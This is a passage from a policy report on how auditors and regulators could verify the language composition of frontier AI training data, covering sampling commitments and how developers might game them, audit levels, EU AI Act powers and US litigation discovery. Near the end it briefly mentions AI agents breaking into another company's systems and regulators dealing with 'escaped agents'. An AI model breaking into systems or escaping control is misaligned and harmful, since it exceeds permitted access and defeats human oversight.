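A developer could prepare many commitments to the same data, each with different random digits, and show the auditor only the one with the most flattering sample. Karamuk and colleagues consider a set of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, from which the auditor sees 100. A single sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but a developer who secretly makes five attempts gets at least one clean sample 88% of the time. The trick is less useful for inflating one category's share of the data. With 100 attempts, a developer whose data was 2.1% Arabic could expect a best result of only about 2.5%. To prevent the trick, the auditor names the audit in advance and requires a receipt from every server. The trick fails if at least one honest server accepts only one commitment under that name.

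The developer could also commit to a showcase corpus with plenty of Swahili and train on something else, which a commitment alone can't prevent. Choi's method could connect the committed corpus to the training run if the developer derived the document order and starting weights from the published commitment and kept its checkpoints. As an easier check, the developer could withhold 10,000 randomly chosen passages from training, and the auditor could then test whether the model predicted passages from the committed corpus better than the withheld ones. The withheld passages would give the auditor closely matched unseen text, which membership tests usually lack. The auditor would have to draw the test passages after training, because otherwise the developer could train on those and skip the rest. A positive result would show that the developer had trained on the committed corpus, but it wouldn't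 rule out other training data.

Data added later is harder to rule out. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers fine-tuning by an outside company, lists secretly adding uncommitted data among the ways to cheat. A developer can commit to each new batch before using it, as Choi and colleagues suggest, but it can't do this for data that a model generates during reinforcement learning. An auditor could also compare the computing power used with the amount the declared corpus should need. If that comparison could miss additions of up to 5%, the developer could hide 500 billion tokens in this example. Even if they were all English, Arabic's share would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Hidden additions of this size matter far more for copyright or deliberate sabotage than for language shares.

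An auditor can easily hire Arabic speakers to label text in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement, but might struggle to find two speakers of a rare language such as Dzongkha who will do the same. Volunteers working from home, like Kreutzer's, would be a security risk. The auditor could reduce this risk by showing them only a sentence or two from each passage, without its source, but short texts are the hardest to label. If nobody can label a language, the auditor should report this rather than use the classifier's guess.

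The protocol doesn't determine whether 2.1% is the right share of Arabic. As with the tolerances in the EU's draft bias standard, fixing the target in advance helps only if the developer hasn't already counted the languages in its data, and it almost certainly has. It would be better for a regulator or standards body to set the target. Otherwise, the audit can confirm that the corpus is 52% English but not that it is representative.

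### Where this fits in proposals for AI audits

Audits of this kind would need an organisation to carry them out and rules for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to non-public information check frontier developers' claims about safety and security. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The costs and dates are their rough estimates from January 2026:

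| Level | Duration | Access relevant to training data | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Company statements about its training processes | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Records of computing use | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, ongoing | Detailed computing records, including "proof of training" | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
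| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of the training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In describing the levels, they mention inspecting training data only at AAL-4. However, their glossary includes training data in "white-box" access, which auditors get at AAL-3 and above.

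The proposal's audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Representativeness isn't one of the proposal's aims, but unintended behaviour includes biased outputs and unreliable performance, so an auditor investigating poor answers in Swahili might have grounds to examine the data. An auditor following the proposal could still ignore a claim that a corpus is diverse, because that is hardly a safety claim.

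Reserving data inspection for the top level makes sense for ruling out deliberate deception, which requires proof that the developer trained on the data it showed. The sampling protocol needs much less, and a developer and an auditor could carry it out within the few weeks of an AAL-1 audit. The auditor could state in the report that they took the developer's word that the committed corpus was the one used for training. This would be weaker than an AAL-4 finding but much stronger than "substantial representation".

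### Developers' objections

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", but only of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, not regulatory compliance. It objects that repeating a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing and may expose sensitive intellectual property, and that developers can't always share their infrastructure securely. It also notes that few organisations are qualified to do the work.

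Cost is a strong objection to methods that rerun training or prove every step, but a weak one to sampling, where the main expenses are a few hundred hours of labelling and the auditor's fee.

The security objection is stronger. Ten thousand random passages are only a millionth of the corpus, but they would let the auditor estimate the share of books, code or licensed news to within about a percentage point. The European Commission let developers keep this mix confidential. Brundage and colleagues point to arrangements already used in other industries, such as the "clean rooms" where a company's prospective buyers examine its secrets, and to penalties for auditors who leak. The developer could also remove the sources from the passages and let the auditor record only their languages. This would protect most of the secret, though a labeller could still tell a novel from a forum post.

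Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that privacy law limits access to some datasets, and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. A contract can deal with some of this, for instance by specifying who may enter the room, but it can't remove the risk that the commitment itself creates. The secret random digits stop a publisher from computing the code for its own article and looking for a match. But if a court later obtained the corpus, the commitment would show whether the developer had altered or deleted anything since training. A regulator would welcome this, but it gives a developer that expects copyright suits a reason to refuse.

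## What regulators and courts can compel

Some regulators and courts can compel a developer to give access to data that it could withhold from a voluntary auditor. In the EU, the clearest power to demand data applies to high-risk systems. The powers over general-purpose models explicitly cover only information and the model itself. American courts have let plaintiffs search OpenAI's training data, but only for evidence relevant to their own claims.

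### The AI Office's powers over models

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, request the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep. The Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

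If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. It can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate systemic risks, even if it has no doubts about the developer's paperwork.

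Neither article mentions training data, and neither do the detailed rules for evaluations in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Those rules list access to the model's weights, its source code, the machines that host it, and its internal state while it runs. Access may extend to everything the developer's own employees can see.

The stronger argument seems to be that this doesn't cover the corpus. The rules concern access to a model, and a corpus isn't part of the model. The Act's drafters also named data sets explicitly in the powers over high-risk systems, so they could have done so here. A lawyer could still argue that the corpus is covered, since the list is open-ended and some employees can presumably read the data.

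Article 91 is more promising because the number of tokens in each language is plainly "information". In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims "substantial representation across EU official languages", and the AI Office could request each language's share to check this. OpenAI could reply that the template requires only a description in words, so the shares aren't necessary for assessing compliance. Recital 108 would give this argument some support. It says the Office should monitor the duties on copyright and public summaries without assessing the training data work by work for copyright compliance. Counting tokens by language isn't a copyright assessment, but the recital suggests that lawmakers expected the Office to look mainly at the summary.

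A written answer has some value even if nobody inspects the corpus, because the European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It normally has five years to do so. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer that gave the Office a false figure for Arabic's share would therefore be taking a real risk, unlike one that publishes only vague wording.

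### Where the law names the data

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on high-risk systems, have a much more explicit power to inspect data. *Article 74* of the EU AI Act requires providers to give them full access, including remote access, to the training, validation and testing data sets used to develop a high-risk system, as far as the authorities need it for their work. To get source code, an authority must first show that checks based on the data and documentation were not enough.

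With this power, an inspector could count the foreign diplomas in the hiring records behind the Belgian nursing tool. But Article 10's requirement that data be representative won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

The same inspector would have trouble examining the pretraining corpus of the frontier model on which the tool is built. Article 74 requires the provider of the high-risk system to give access, and the Belgian firm has never had the corpus. Even if a court decided that the corpus was "used for the development" of the tool, the authority would have to get it from a company that may have no office in Belgium.

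The July 2026 amendments opened a more direct route. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises, and can demand data sets. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office's remit includes AI in very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under that act. But CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions to the Office's exclusive remit, including certain high-risk uses, law enforcement and financial institutions.

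The Office could therefore demand a frontier developer's training data if the developer's own product counted as high-risk, which it might under the Commission's draft guidelines, and no exception applied. This gives developers that want to keep their data private a strong reason to clearly rule out high-risk uses.

Under Article 75a, regulators can demand information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A company can ignore a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct, but it must comply with a formal decision. Inspectors can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and order it to keep records. Inspectors visiting a Dublin office could not access a corpus stored in Oregon unless the office's staff could open it remotely.

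Outsiders can start this process, since the AI Office may act on a complaint. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer whose firm represents model providers reports that the Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers. A Maltese researcher could submit evidence that a chatbot performs badly in Maltese, but would not get to see the model's training data. In proceedings against a model's developer, the Commission's rules also forbid it to disclose business secrets, with exceptions mainly for the developer's right to a defence.

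### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the requests were headed "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the European Commission had sent AI developers two sets of questions. One went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered security, including how they prevent model theft. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal questions on copyright, but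 she didn't name them. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

The AI Accountability Lab says that the EU AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries of training data. The public accounts mention no questions about languages or representativeness. The European Commission says in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the Office will check whether summaries conform to the template. That check should catch the missing lists of crawled domains, but not a false statement about languages entered in the right box.

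The same document recommends that developers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, more about the use of their works from particular web domains. The Commission is also considering legislation for early 2027, and MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that the Commission's review covers whether rightsholders have enough information about training data. A binding right to such answers would modestly help people outside the copyright dispute. If every Breton publisher asked about its own site, together they could establish that a corpus contained Breton text, and roughly which kinds, but not what share of the corpus it made up.

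Since August, the Commission has focused mostly on safety. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described security incidents at the laboratories as the first test of the rules. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This priority is reasonable in a year when AI agents broke into another company's systems, but a complaint about the share of Maltese in a training corpus would probably wait a long time.

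The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. The AI Office may learn a good deal about training data in these meetings, but the public wouldn't know what it learned.

### What plaintiffs have seen

In a US civil case, each side must give the other relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Judges usually issue a protective order that limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. Copyright plaintiffs have used discovery to gain more access to a frontier developer's training data than any regulator is known to have had.

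Authors suing OpenAI in San Francisco agreed with the company on inspection rules in September 2024. OpenAI would put its training data on a secured computer, without internet access, at its office there. Inspectors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log, and could not bring phones or cameras into the room. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

In a separate case in New York, OpenAI gave The New York Times and the Daily News two virtual machines on which to search for their articles. In November 2024, after the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. The engineers recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, and the publishers said they couldn't show where their articles had been used without these. The publishers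 didn't accuse OpenAI of acting deliberately. OpenAI blamed a configuration change the publishers had requested, and denied that any evidence was missing. The publishers' inspection depended on equipment run by OpenAI, the company they were inspecting.

Companies can also delete training data before anyone sues. Court papers unsealed in 2024 showed that OpenAI had deleted two collections of books, books1 and books2, that it had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI said it deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. The two collections made up about 16% of GPT-3's training mix by weight, so even an inspector with access to everything OpenAI still held could not have measured the languages in the whole mix. A power to order companies to keep data, like the one in Article 75a, only helps if a regulator uses it before the data is deleted.

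More became public about Anthropic's sources in a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup. According to the ruling, the company had downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site LibGen and at least two million from another, and had later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Anthropic chose different subsets of this library to train different models. The ruling did not break down any of those subsets by language.

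Anthropic's settlement with the authors then produced a public list of about 480,000 works. The list is not a representative sample of Claude's training data. It covers about 7% of the downloaded copies, because the settlement excluded duplicates and any book that lacked an identifying number or a timely US copyright registration. Few books published only in Polish or Swahili would have that registration, so the list would look overwhelmingly English even if the downloaded books were in many languages. Anthropic also didn't necessarily train on every book it downloaded.

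Protective orders have kept most of what plaintiffs' experts found in the companies' datasets confidential. But even the full results would reveal little about representativeness, because the experts were looking for their clients' works. If a newspaper found five million of its articles, at 1,000 tokens each, in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.05% of the corpus, and the search would reveal nothing about the rest. Combining the results from every plaintiff wouldn't solve the problem, since those who sue in American courts are mostly American publishers and authors writing in English.

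#### A lawsuit about the mix itself

A court could order more useful disclosures, but federal rules limit discovery to evidence that is relevant to a claim and proportionate to the case. A plaintiff whose claim was about the mix of the training data might have a right to a count of Arabic documents, but a novelist suing over copyright does not.

The New York case provides a precedent for ordering a random sample. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant to the dispute. The sampling protocol described earlier would need only 10,000 passages, most of which would probably be less private than people's chats.

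A court would need a legal claim to justify ordering disclosure of the training data, and one is hard to find. A customer could sue for false advertising if a developer falsely said its corpus was representative. But American courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on, and a developer could easily defend words like "diverse" or "substantial" on that ground. A rejected job applicant suing over a discriminatory hiring tool would have a stronger claim, but could usually prove discrimination from the tool's decisions, so a judge might see no need to order disclosure of the pretraining corpus.

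### Audits in the United States

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes this as the first such requirement in a state law. The statute resembles California's SB 53, which makes developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. An auditor checking such a framework would look at training data only where the framework mentions it. For instance, if a developer had promised to filter out papers on dangerous viruses, the auditor might check the filter but would not need to count the languages in the data.

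The voluntary route is less settled. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which will determine what the auditors must check, aren't due until 31 January 2027. The emphasis on controls and safety teams suggests that the auditors will examine procedures. They could still test whether a company keeps accurate records of its datasets, which would make any later count more trustworthy, but the companies haven't publicly committed to including this.

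### What an authority would need after getting access

Regulators would need enough staff to examine a training corpus as well as access to it. The best public evidence on staffing concerns the AI Office, whose AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk. The report also says that limits on staff and budget have hampered enforcement. The unit is only one part of the Office, but it also has to deal with cyberattacks and escaped agents.

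A small team could label the sample of 10,000 passages described earlier. Computing needn't be an obstacle either. At four bytes a token, 10 trillion tokens take up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Checking that the developer trained on the data it handed over is harder and requires engineers who understand training runs.

The Office may appoint independent experts. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes a scientific panel that advises the Office and, on request, national authorities. When choosing an expert for a model evaluation, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it could make experts on small languages hard to find, because the few researchers who build technology for those languages may already work with a large developer.

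The European Commission employs translators for all 24 official EU languages, which almost no other auditor does. They could check whether pages labelled Maltese or Irish are really in those languages. They would be less help with Breton, Kurdish or Swahili, and a national authority would have translators for fewer languages.

An open letter from civil society groups and researchers, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, urges the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its examples are computing use and evaluation results, not training data.

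More staff wouldn't give regulators a legal threshold for representativeness. Suppose the AI Office established that Maltese made up 0.001% of a frontier corpus. The rules for general-purpose models set no minimum, so the developer would have broken the law only if it had misdescribed its data. For a high-risk system, an inspector could invoke the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative". But until the European standards are ready, the inspector would have to decide how large a gap is too large and defend that choice in court against a company that had chosen a different limit.
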